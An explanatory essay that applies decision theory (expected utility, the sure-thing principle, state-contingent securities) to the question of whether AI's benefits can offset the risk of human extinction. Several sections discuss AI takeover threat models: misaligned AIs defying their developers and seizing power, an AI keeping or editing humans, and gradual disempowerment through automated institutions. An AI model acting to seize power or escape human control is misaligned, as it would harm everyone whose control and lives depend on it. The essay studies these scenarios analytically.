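# Can AI's benefits offset extinction risk if they are paid only when humanity survives?

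## The argument and the ideas it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of thinking could bring very large gains. Its developers, and the governments that back them, speak of cures for cancer, longer lives and fast economic growth whose proceeds everyone might share. Many researchers also believe that such AI could kill everyone or permanently take power from people. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) wrote that AI might raise living standards by more than electricity or the internet did, and might carry greater risks than nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned, accusing Anthropic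 and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

People who favour continuing to develop AI often argue that the gains are large enough to justify the risk of extinction. The term *AI dividend* covers all such gains, whether money, health, longer life or services.

One reply is that AI's benefits cannot offset extinction, however large they are, because people receive them only if humanity survives. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to take the cancer drug or spend the money. If AI kills no one, people enjoy both, but there is no catastrophe to offset.

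This reply is partly right. But ordinary gambles also put the gain and the loss in different futures, and people accept many of them with good reason. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. A few ideas from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, help show which part of the reply is right.

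### States, probabilities and utilities

Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* introduces the subject with a person deciding whether to spend a year on a boat in the Caribbean or stay at home. How the year turns out depends on whether the boat is seaworthy, which she neither controls nor knows yet. "The boat is seaworthy" and "the boat is not seaworthy" are two *states of the world*. A state of the world is one complete way things might turn out, based on facts the chooser does not know when choosing. The states must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. A choice and a state together produce an outcome. For example, if she goes and the boat is not seaworthy, she gets a year at sea with storm damage.

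Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made this layout standard, wanted a complete state to include everything that might matter to the chooser. Thoma admits that the boat example falls far short of that, since the sailor will also care whether her money lasts the year. In practice, people group many detailed states into a few coarse ones, which does no harm as long as the detailed version would have led to the same choice.

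The *probability* of a state is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely it is, and the probabilities of all the states on the list add up to 1. Sometimes the number comes from long records, as with house fires. For an event that has never happened, it can only measure how strongly someone believes it will happen, given the evidence.

*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, and it is higher for outcomes the chooser prefers. It differs from money, because a second million usually adds less to a life than the first. The scale has no natural zero or unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares it to temperature, which people can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit without changing any fact about the weather. A utility of 0 therefore means "worthless" only if someone has chosen to assign 0 to worthless outcomes.

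*Expected utility* combines the two. For each choice, multiply how good each state would be by the probability of that state, and add up the results:

EU(choice) = p(state 1) × u(outcome in state 1) + p(state 2) × u(outcome in state 2) + …

Thoma gives the boat a 50% chance of being seaworthy and sets the utilities at 200 for a good year at sea, 20 for a year with storm damage and 100 for a year at home. Going has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, and staying has 100, so the sailor should go according to expected utility theory. The word "expected" can mislead, because if she goes she will get either 200 or 20, never 110. If she gets 20, she does not benefit from the 200 she could have had.

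### The payoff table

The same layout fits the choice about AI. One option is to build advanced AI. The other is the *status quo*, which is what people can expect if nobody builds it, including their ordinary risk of death. The unknown fact is whether the AI would kill people. In a *survival state*, people build advanced AI and no catastrophe follows. In a *catastrophe state*, AI kills everyone or permanently takes power from people. In the table, catastrophe means that everyone dies.

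| | AI would spare people (90%) | AI would kill everyone (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI | 7 (survival state) | 0 (catastrophe state) | 6.3 |
| Keep the status quo | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the utilities are based on Jones's work. Jones starts from the common American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. He sets the utility of death at 0. He then uses a standard formula for how extra consumption loses value as people consume more. In one of his main cases, the formula is u = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Life today (c = 1) has a utility of 6. Doubling everyone's consumption raises that to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and no amount of wealth raises it above 7. So the 7 in the table already represents about the largest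 material benefit this formula allows. Jones treats longer life separately because it can add more utility than consumption does.

The 10% is a round number close to the one Hubinger named, and it has no such basis. Jones describes the yearly risks in his simple model as "completely made up".

With these figures, building AI has a higher expected utility than the status quo, since 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.3, compared with 6. Catastrophe would lower utility by six points from today's level and success would raise it by only one, but success is nine times as likely. The result doesn't depend on giving catastrophe a utility of zero. If 100 is added to every utility in the table, building AI scores 106.3 and the status quo 106, so the lead is the same.

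### The argument in four lines

Set out in full, the reply to the defenders of the gamble has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People receive the AI dividend only in survival states.
2. The loss falls only in catastrophe states.
3. A gain can offset a loss only if it reaches those who lose, in the state where they lose.
4. So the AI dividend cannot offset the catastrophe.

For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the first two lines can be read off the table, with the 7 in one column and the 0 in the other. They are compatible with Jones's remark that the state of the world in which AI raises living standards most is also the one that seems most likely to bring existential risk. He is describing a broad state in which AI turns out to be extremely powerful. It includes some futures in which the AI serves people and others in which it kills them, and people receive the dividend only in the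 former. Jones's point is that these very good and very bad futures have a common cause.

The argument depends mainly on its third line, which requires a gain to go to the right people and to reach them in the right state. Money for the survivors of an accident fails the first condition for those who died. The AI dividend would go to the right people but fails the second condition, because everyone alive would enjoy it in the survival state but die without it in the catastrophe state.

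Line 4 can be read as a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is that no dividend, however large, could justify the risk. The weak conclusion is that a dividend does nothing for people in the catastrophe state, so the risk needs a justification other than the dividend, perhaps that the risk is tiny, that the people exposed to it agreed to it, or that not advancing AI is dangerous too.

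Suppose a larger dividend raised the value of the survival state in the table from 7 to 70. The value of extinction would still be 0. Anyone can accept that, and the weak conclusion requires nothing more. But the expected utility of building AI would rise from 6.3 to 63, and a defender of the strong conclusion has to explain why this increase doesn't matter. The premises don't explain it. They also don't include probabilities, so if they ruled out a 10% risk of extinction no matter how large the dividend, they would also rule out a risk of one in a billion, which very few people would accept.

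### Two meanings of "offset"

The trouble is that "offset" has two meanings. It can mean *outweigh*, which is to make a choice better overall in expectation, regardless of who gains or in which state of the world. It can also mean *compensate*, which is to make good a loss to the person who suffers it. The mathematician Olle Häggström has the first meaning in mind when he summarises Bostrom as holding that the potential gains "outweigh even a fairly large risk of total disaster". That view does not assume that the dead will receive anything.

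If "offset" means outweigh, premise 3 is doubtful. The prospect of a good year at sea raises the sailor's expected utility of going, even though she won't have that year if the boat leaks. If the premise applied to her case, the prospect of a good voyage could never weigh against the chance of a bad one, and nearly every choice with an uncertain result would be ruled out for the same reason.

If "offset" means compensate, the premise is plausible. Fire insurance compensates homeowners because it pays them after their houses burn. A company that paid only the owners whose houses were still standing would compensate nobody, however much it paid. On this reading, line 4 means that the AI dividend compensates no one whom AI kills, which is true and amounts to the weak conclusion.

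Premise 3 is easy to accept with insurance in mind, but applying line 4 to the whole gamble requires a further, contested moral claim, that nobody may run or impose a deadly risk unless the victims will get something back.

### Who argues this way

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to the argument in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, where they answer the common complaint that if AI is delayed, sick people it could have cured will die. They reply that this would be true, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people" it was supposed to cure. They hardly need premise 3, though, because they think that rushing ahead would very probably end in catastrophe, and when the risk is that high, plain expected utility also favors not building AI. Raising the risk in the table from 10% to 90%, for example, lowers the expected utility of building AI to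 0.7, far below the status quo.

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, puts the argument more bluntly, calling economic growth and cures for disease "meaningless if the price is everyone on earth dying". This is correct if the catastrophe happens. But the gamble carries a chance of everyone dying, not a certainty, and the quoted claim leaves open whether a benefit could be worth that chance.

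The post fills that gap with a separate argument about repetition. Someone who plays Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round, with one bullet in six chambers, has a roughly one in 80 million chance of surviving, and raising the prize to a billion dollars doesn't improve those odds. Likewise, the post argues, if humanity accepts a risk of extinction whenever the benefits look good enough, it will eventually go extinct, and people who can always put off drawing the line will never draw it, so they must draw it now. This is a serious objection to taking such risks repeatedly, but a weaker one to taking a single risk. A commenter on the post points out that success with AI might bring lasting safety and so end the series of risks. The arithmetic also assumes that the risks don't shrink. If the first were 10% and each later one were half the size of the one before, humanity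 would have about an 81% chance of surviving them all, even if the series never ended.

Even this post treats the risk from AI as acceptable if AI would lower the total risk of extinction, for instance by helping to prevent nuclear war, or if the alternative would be a fate worse than extinction, such as a worldwide tyranny. The exception for nuclear war fits premise 3 rather well, because the people AI saved would receive its benefit in the state in which they would otherwise have died.

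The best-known advocate of a similar idea is Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology. On the podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026, he said that an AI that solves cancer would not prevent an AI from going rogue and outdoing every military strategist, whereas the rogue AI could end the benefits. He called this a general asymmetry between AI's upsides and downsides. According to AI for Good, a platform of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, he had earlier compared the benefits to a skyscraper, which is no help, however tall, if AI can also undermine its foundation.

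Harris's claim that upsides cannot prevent downsides is about what changes the probabilities at the head of the columns, whereas the argument about states is about what people receive within each column. A benefit can compensate for a harm without preventing it, as fire insurance does when it pays the owner of a house that has burned down. Suppose instead that AI helped to design vaccines that cut the risk of a man-made plague, and the 10% in the table fell to 8%. That upside would prevent part of a downside, contrary to Harris's claim, but anyone who died in the remaining 8% of cases would still get nothing from the dividend.

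Harris's other claim, that downsides can undermine upsides, is closer to the argument because it gives a reason for premise 1. He put it most clearly in April 2026, when he told the writer Sam Harris that a pathogen able to wipe out humanity "undermines a world in which cancer drugs are relevant at all" (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). He draws a milder lesson from this than the strong conclusion. He wants people to deal with the dangers first and collect the benefits afterwards, like the child in the marshmallow test who gets two marshmallows by waiting.

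In the same conversation he gave a second example, an AI that brings economic growth of 10 to 15% and also produces cyberweapons that can take down the entire financial system. That catastrophe would destroy money, including any dividend paid in money, but the cancer drug would still work.

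## Which benefits are lost in which catastrophes

Some of AI's benefits have already arrived, and AI could do terrible, permanent damage while leaving most people alive. The payoff table makes premise 1 look obvious because it includes only benefits that come after success and only catastrophes that kill everyone.

### When the benefits arrive

People already enjoy some of AI's benefits. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, quotes OpenAI as reporting that its employees hand repetitive programming work, such as writing tests, to the company's coding tool Codex. They will have benefited from the hours they saved last month even if AI kills everyone next year, so premise 1 is false for gains like these. But these gains do little to justify the gamble, because people keep them whether or not anyone builds more advanced AI, so they add the same amount to both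 rows of the table.

Other gains would come from further progress but arrive before the harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple model in which AI gradually takes over every task people do. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who earned more while wages were rising would have benefited, even if a catastrophe followed.

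Jones's formula gives a rough estimate of such a boom's value. Wealth can raise the value of a year of life from 6 to at most 7, so each year of boom adds no more value than two extra months of ordinary life, and ten years add at most 20 months' worth. A thirty-year-old who enjoyed all ten years and then died would still lose decades of life. Governments or developers could also deliberately make payments earlier.

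The largest promised benefits depend on success. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes several of these promises, including two about a future in which AI does most of the work that now earns people a living. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposes taxing capital instead of labour and using the money to give citizens wealth and ownership directly. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, says the answer could be "as simple as a large universal basic income for everyone", though he suspects that this would be only a small part of it.

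Finally, some benefits make the catastrophe less likely. Thompson cites a 2024 model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which faster technological development never raises existential risk and may lower it, because safety also arrives sooner. Cutting the risk in the payoff table from 10% to 8%, as the vaccines did in the earlier example, would raise the expected utility of building AI from 6.3 to 6.44, which extra wealth could not do. But such benefits have to come in time, because a safety technique that researchers discover after losing control of an AI may be useless.

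| Benefit | Everyone dies | Many people die | People live but permanently lose power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already enjoyed | Everyone has had it | Everyone has had it | Everyone has had it |
| Arrives shortly before | People have had it, briefly | People have had it, and survivors may keep it | People have had it, and may lose it |
| Depends on success | Nobody gets it | Survivors and heirs may get it | People may get it but cannot insist on it |
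| Lowers the risk | Too late to help | May still save some people | Too late to restore their power |

### When some people survive

Extinction is the simplest case, since all the benefits are lost when nobody is left to receive them. It is also harder to bring about than a disaster that leaves survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live far apart in very different conditions and some might adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would adapt well enough to survive.

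Suppose a rogue AI releases a plague that kills a third of humanity before people regain control. The survivors can still take the cancer drug. If everyone had held shares in a national AI fund, the heirs of the dead could inherit them, though this may not make up for the loss to the dead. Premise 1 is then false of the state as a whole, because some people in it receive the dividend, but it remains true of each person who died.

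However, humanity may survive a catastrophe and still lose AI's benefits. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe an irreversible collapse, in which people remain alive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. A cancer drug needs factories and hospitals, and survivors without them would have little chance of receiving it.

AI might also take over and leave some people alive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction if AIs defying their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. In the other 75% of cases, it estimates that around 35% of people would die, which brings expected deaths to about half of humanity. These are rough guesses about a very speculative subject. If they are anywhere near right, most takeovers would leave a majority of people alive, and any benefits the survivors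 received would depend on AIs they could not overrule.

### People who are alive but powerless

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and of any realistic way to regain it. They note that people might still survive and even prosper. Powerful AI does not by definition disempower people, and Bales asks in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* what else must be true for people to lose power when AI gains it.

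Kulveit and colleagues offer one answer, which does not require any AI to seize power. They observe that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed protects people more.

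AI could remove that protection gradually. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to faster rivals, and a government that keeps people in charge of its army and administration fears falling behind other countries. As people earn less, they spend less, so production shifts towards what AI-run businesses buy. The state comes to depend on taxes on AI profits. Automated police do not mutiny, and they might be able to stop a protest before it spreads. Elections might continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring voters. Voters could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies replacing them would spend their growing wealth on influencing the same state.

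Economic theory gives some support to the part about income. Restrepo (2025) analyses an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that labour's share of GDP converges to zero. Wages converge to the cost of the computing power that would do the same job, so they need not vanish, but people who live on them would receive an ever smaller share of the economy's income.

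A basic income would replace people's lost wages but not their lost influence, because they would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which get their revenue largely from oil or similar sources and so have less reason to answer to their citizens.

Rulers who do not need their citizens' taxes may still support them. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to give most citizens a decent standard of living, though very little political power. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is wrong to include these two countries with Venezuela as places where most citizens live in abject poverty. But rulers provide this support partly to keep citizens loyal, and a ruler with automated police could manage with less loyalty. The paper sensibly urges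 governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people, but a later government could repeal the tax unless people had some power to stop it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal on the legal status of AI agents, is more hopeful. It replies that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments can support those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect these powers to survive formally but weaken in practice, so much depends on whether voters act while their votes still have influence. They may have more time than the theory suggests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power, and a worried public might interrupt it.

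Kulveit and colleagues allow for a mild outcome, *relative disempowerment*, in which people keep considerable wealth but lose influence. In the harsher outcome, *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

The mild outcome is a problem for the argument that benefits cannot offset catastrophe. If everyone's consumption doubles, the people who lose power receive the dividend in that same outcome, so it meets the condition in premise 3. Whether the dividend is large enough to offset their loss depends on how much control over the future is worth, which a formula based on consumption, like Jones's, cannot measure. Kulveit and colleagues would call the loss enormous even if nobody's quality of life fell.

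### Would AI provide for people who could not make it?

If AIs held all the power, people would get a dividend only if the AIs had some reason to provide one, and one possible reason is self-interest. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and needs zinc that people own to make paperclips. If people can punish theft at a reasonable cost, it pays for the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, taking everything would drive them away. If they can't leave either, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, like an autocrat who taxes his subjects instead of plundering them, because people with nothing left produce less the next year. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity might pay in advance if people otherwise refused to produce more than they needed to live.

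People do worse in each successive case, but Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

Thompson's model is weakest in assuming that people would go on producing something worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* that an AI which valued something people make would usually find a better way to make it. Until then, it might keep people in miserable conditions, as factory farms keep chickens because that is the cheapest way to get eggs. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares makes a similar point about horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived and which remain because some people like them. *AI rights for human safety*, which considers giving AIs property rights, treats it as a key question whether people would keep an advantage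 in producing anything. Thompson's model requires that advantage, and it also requires people's output to be worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use.

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit complains more broadly that economists writing about a world with AGI often assume its basic structure will stay the same. This is a fair worry about any model in which people still have property to sell and a superintelligence still finds it worth buying.

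The better argument for optimism is that keeping people alive would take very little of an AI's resources. Replying to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. He puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and humanity would spend far more than that on protecting nature or on respecting gods that most people doubt exist. An AI with many untidy preferences might likewise care slightly about the civilisation that made it, and that could be enough. Redwood Research thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 70% likely that they would have one strong enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. One commenter puts the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

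Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that even if preserving humans takes few resources, this does not help unless the AI cares about the right thing. Concern for people would be one preference among many, and the others would distort it. The AI might preserve humans but edit them to suit its taste. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them. They think free, flourishing people are a very small part of the range of things that an AI with slightly humane preferences might produce.

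The two sides are closer than their probabilities suggest. Soares concedes in his exchange with Christiano that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something like humans, and says he is not highly confident that humanity would be denied a small future somewhere. But he does not count an optimised imitation of humanity as people surviving. Redwood Research allows that an AI with a slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. The chance of receiving Altman's wealth or Amodei's basic income is therefore far below Redwood's 70%. Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but it gives little reason to expect that survivors would live comfortably.

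Premise 1 therefore holds only for people whom AI kills, who never receive the benefits that depended on AI going well. If AI kills everyone, the premise is exactly true and needs no forecast. If people permanently lose power, they receive such benefits only if the institutions or AIs in power choose to provide them, so the premise becomes a prediction that could turn out false. For gains that people have already received, it is false now. Someone who offers a basic income as a reason to accept the risk of disempowerment should therefore be able to say who could still enforce its payment.

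## What an expected-value sum shows and what it hides

In the payoff table, building AI has the higher expected value, 6.3 to 6, even though nobody receives the dividend if AI kills everyone. The sum includes no dividend for the outcome where everyone is dead, though it can look as if it does. In 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.3, the dividend is part of the 7, which is multiplied only by the 90% chance that people survive.

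But the sum ends in a single number, and very different policies can have the same one.

### Two policies worth 6.3

Suppose a government could instead support only narrow AI tools, such as drug-design programs, and that these could never threaten humanity. Everyone would be somewhat better off, with a utility of 6.3. On Jones's formula, a rise in consumption of about 43% would give people the same utility.

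| | AI would spare people (90%) | AI would kill everyone (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI | 7 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Support only narrow tools | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Expected utility theory ranks the two policies equally. Someone who knows only that a policy's expected utility is 6.3 cannot tell whether it carries a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies.

Savage's theory needs options that have the same value in every state, which he called constant acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Luce and Suppes that no act could produce total bliss for everyone even in states where a meteor wipes out the human race. The narrow-tools policy also has the same value in every state, but it is less fanciful, because the two columns differ only in what advanced AI would do if somebody built it, and under this policy nobody does. Meteors and wars could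 still happen in either column, so the 6.3 has to be an average over those dangers, as the 6 for the status quo already is.

Many people would still prefer the narrow tools. They could argue that 0 is too high a score for extinction. If extinction scored −10, building AI would be worth only 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 10 = 5.3, less than the status quo. Or they could accept all the scores but deny that people should choose simply by adding them up, weighted by probability.

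### Why the theory values each state separately

One argument for relying on an expected-value sum is that over many similar and independent gambles, the average result will very probably be close to the expected utility of each one. An insurer with a million policies therefore has good reason to use expected values. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people make many important decisions only a few times, such as what career to follow. The argument is weaker still for extinction, because humanity cannot make up for it with later good results.

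A better argument starts from rules for consistent preferences, called axioms. Mathematicians have proved that anyone who obeys certain sets of these rules will choose as if maximising expected utility. The rule that matters most here comes from what Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) quotes his example of a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

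This reasoning alone doesn't settle whether to build AI, because someone would build it if they knew it would spare people but not if they knew it would kill them. But Savage drew a more general rule from the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* explains it as ignoring, when comparing two acts, the states in which they have identical consequences.

Suppose two designs for advanced AI would both kill everyone in the catastrophe state, but in the survival state one is worth 7 and the other 6.5. Under Savage's rule, the chooser can ignore the catastrophe state and prefer the design worth 7. With a 0.9 probability of survival, its expected utility is higher by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The difference would still be 0.45 if both designs left people with 6 in the catastrophe state instead of killing them. The outcome in one state doesn't affect how much an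 improvement in another state is worth.

The *independence axiom* does the same job when the probabilities are given in advance, as in a lottery. Mongin (2019) states it for any lotteries p, q and r and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1:

p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.

Under the independence axiom, mixing the same third possibility into two options, with the same probability, should not change which of them a person prefers. For example, anyone who prefers life with the better of two AI designs to life with the worse one should also prefer a 90% chance of the former to a 90% chance of the latter when the remaining 10% is extinction either way. Mongin warns that independence and the sure-thing principle are not mathematically equivalent, although early decision theorists often treated them as the same.

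Economists at first worried that the independence axiom ignored how some goods are worth more together. *The Early Debates*, a page on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, answers with an example about two travel agencies. One offers a free ticket to Paris and the other a free ticket to London, and a customer prefers Paris. Both agencies then announce a 20% chance that customers will receive vouchers for London theatres instead of their ticket. Because no customer can receive both a ticket and vouchers, the vouchers give no reason to switch to the London agency, even though they would make a trip to London more attractive to someone who had both.

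The argument against the AI dividend relies on the fact that the dividend and the catastrophe never occur together. Decision theorists accept this, and it is why they think it reasonable to value the two separately. They then add the values because the chooser doesn't yet know which will occur. Expected utility theory therefore depends on the separation of states rather than concealing it.

The HET Website also gives a case where independence looks wrong. Someone who hoped to win a trip to Paris but won a film about Paris instead might be disappointed, and so enjoy the film less than someone who never had a chance of the trip. The French economist Maurice Allais objected more generally that people should not value each possible outcome of a gamble in isolation, and some rules for decisions under risk drop independence for this reason. But disappointment is a weak reason to drop it for extinction,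 since nobody would be left to feel it.

### What a dollar is worth after extinction

Savage also assumed that someone who prefers one prize to another should prefer it in every state that has some chance of occurring. Baccelli and Hartmann distinguish this from the rule about identical consequences. Whether rationality requires this further assumption is debatable. If the prizes are sums of money, extinction is a clear exception, because a thousand dollars is better than nothing only while people are alive.

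The usual solution to the problem is to describe the outcomes more fully. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a bathing suit is worth more on a trip to the beach than on a trip to the tennis courts, so the outcome to value is "I bring a bathing suit to the beach", not "I have a bathing suit". Similarly, "people are owed an AI dividend" has to be expanded to "people receive the dividend and are alive to use it" before anyone can value it.

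Arrow (1964), in *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, imagined a separate security for each possible state of the world, which pays one unit of money if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. A ticket that pays a dollar only if the Democrat wins an election is one example. Arrow treated every other security as a bundle of these. A share in an AI company, for instance, pays a lot in states where AI succeeds and little in states where it disappoints. Holding one of Arrow's securities for every state guarantees a dollar, so their prices must add up to a dollar. Otherwise traders could make a riskless profit.

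A claim that pays a dollar only after human extinction would be worth nothing to anyone who planned to hold it until it paid. Extinction may have a probability of 10%, but nobody would be left to spend the dollar and nothing would be for sale. Since the prices of the claims on all states must still add up to a dollar, the claims on the other states must together cost a full dollar, just as they would if extinction were impossible. An ordinary dollar is therefore, in effect, already payable only if somebody survives.

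Traders sometimes pay for claims they never expect to collect. The London Review of Books' *End-of-the-World Trade* describes a kind of insurance that banks were buying during the credit crisis of 2007. It would pay only if about a third of Europe's leading companies, or half of North America's, defaulted on their debts. Cover of $10 million normally cost two or three thousand dollars a year, and by November the price had risen tenfold. The buyers had no reason to think the sellers would survive such a collapse and pay. They wanted the insurance because it offset their other positions, which let them record profits. So even if a claim on extinction had a market price, that price might only reflect how traders could use the claim before any extinction.

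The same problem can distort forecasts. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9% on average, with AI accounting for about eight of those nine percentage points. They caution that this estimate is probably too low. Forecasters earn points for being right, but if humanity went extinct, none would be alive to lose points for having predicted survival.

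*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) uses an economic model to show how a security can pay people in one bad state but not in another. Chen, who works at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest from his outline. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves ordinary households' share of it, so their consumption falls by a quarter. AI stocks do well in that state, so households that own some get money when they most need it. This is the kind of gain premise 3 requires, because it reaches the people who lose in the state where they lose.

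If the leap causes extinction, however, the shares pay nothing, which lowers their price. With a 1% chance of a leap each year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their yearly dividends if a leap never causes extinction, and at 20.5 times if it causes extinction one time in five.

### Counting a conditional gain as certain

An expected-value sum does go wrong if someone forgets that the gain depends on survival. Compared with the status quo, building AI in the payoff table offers a gain of 1 if people survive and a loss of 6 if they do not. The correct comparison multiplies each by its own probability:

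0.9 × 1 = 0.9, against 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

The mistake is to discount the loss but not the gain, perhaps because someone has taken the gain from a forecast that assumed all would go well:

1, against 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

Both comparisons favour building AI, so the error is easy to miss. It overstates the net benefit as 0.4 instead of 0.3. It also raises the risk threshold, the probability of catastrophe p above which building AI is worse than the status quo. The correct threshold solves (1 − p) × 1 = p × 6, which gives p = 1/7, or about 14.3%. The mistaken comparison uses 1 = p × 6, which gives p = 1/6, or about 16.7%. At a risk of 15%, the mistaken comparison still favours building AI, by 1 to 0.9, even though building it would be worth only 0.85 × 7 = 5.95, less than the 6 that people already have.

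The error gets worse as the promised gain grows. Suppose AI could make life twice as valuable, for a gain of 6 instead of 1. The correct threshold would be 50%, but under the mistaken calculation, the gamble would be worth taking at any risk short of certain extinction. If the gain were 12, even certain extinction would be worth accepting under that calculation, because the gain would exceed the 6 lost.

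Chen's paper makes this kind of mistake. Its share prices account for extinction, but it then defines AI development as "socially efficient" if a leap that does not cause extinction produces a positive total surplus. Total consumption rises by half in every such leap, so AI development always meets this definition. It would do so even if 99 leaps in 100 killed everyone, because the definition leaves out both the probability of extinction and the loss it would cause.

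The paper includes extinction again in its analysis of whether households would want to block AI, but gives it a utility of 0. That is a low score in Jones's work, where life today scores 6, but in Chen's paper it is higher than the score of any life, however rich. With the paper's main settings, a consumption of 1 has a utility of −1/3 and a consumption of 2 has −1/24, and no amount of wealth raises utility to 0. Extinction therefore counts as better than survival. The paper calls this choice conservative, because it makes households more favorable to AI and some of them still want to block it. But the choice does not support the paper's other claim, that households able to insure fully against losing their income would never block efficient AI development.

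Chen admits in the preface that this result is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction risk is excluded. He also says that consumption after extinction is better left undefined than set to zero. The paper's model uses illustrative numbers and does not forecast what AI will bring. But anyone who publishes an estimate of AI's benefits could make the same mistake. If their estimate assumes humanity survives, they need to multiply it by the chance of survival before comparing it with an expected loss.

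### Reporting three figures instead of one

A defender of the gamble can reply that these are complaints about bad arithmetic. A correct sum already counts the dividend as zero wherever everyone dies. Growiec and Prettner do it this way. If p is the probability that a misaligned AI kills everyone at once, they value building AI at

p × 0 + (1 − p) × W_A,

where W_A is the value of a future with well-behaved AI, and they compare the result with W_0, the value of a future in which AI never takes over. They also consider an AI that serves people well for some years and then kills them. In that case they count the value of the good years and nothing afterwards, so the gains that people enjoyed before the catastrophe are in the sum too.

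The defender is right that a correct sum miscounts nothing, and someone who accepts the probabilities, the utilities and the axioms has no reason to object that the dividend and the catastrophe fall in different states. But the total alone leaves out information that people may need. The remedy is to report the total together with the probability of catastrophe, the gain if people survive and the loss if they do not. The table does this for the two policies worth 6.3 and for a more cautious AI project with the same expected utility.

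| | Chance that everyone dies | Gain if people survive | Loss if everyone dies | Expected gain over the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI | 10% | 1 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Build a more cautious version | 1% | 0.36 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Support only narrow tools | 0% | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |

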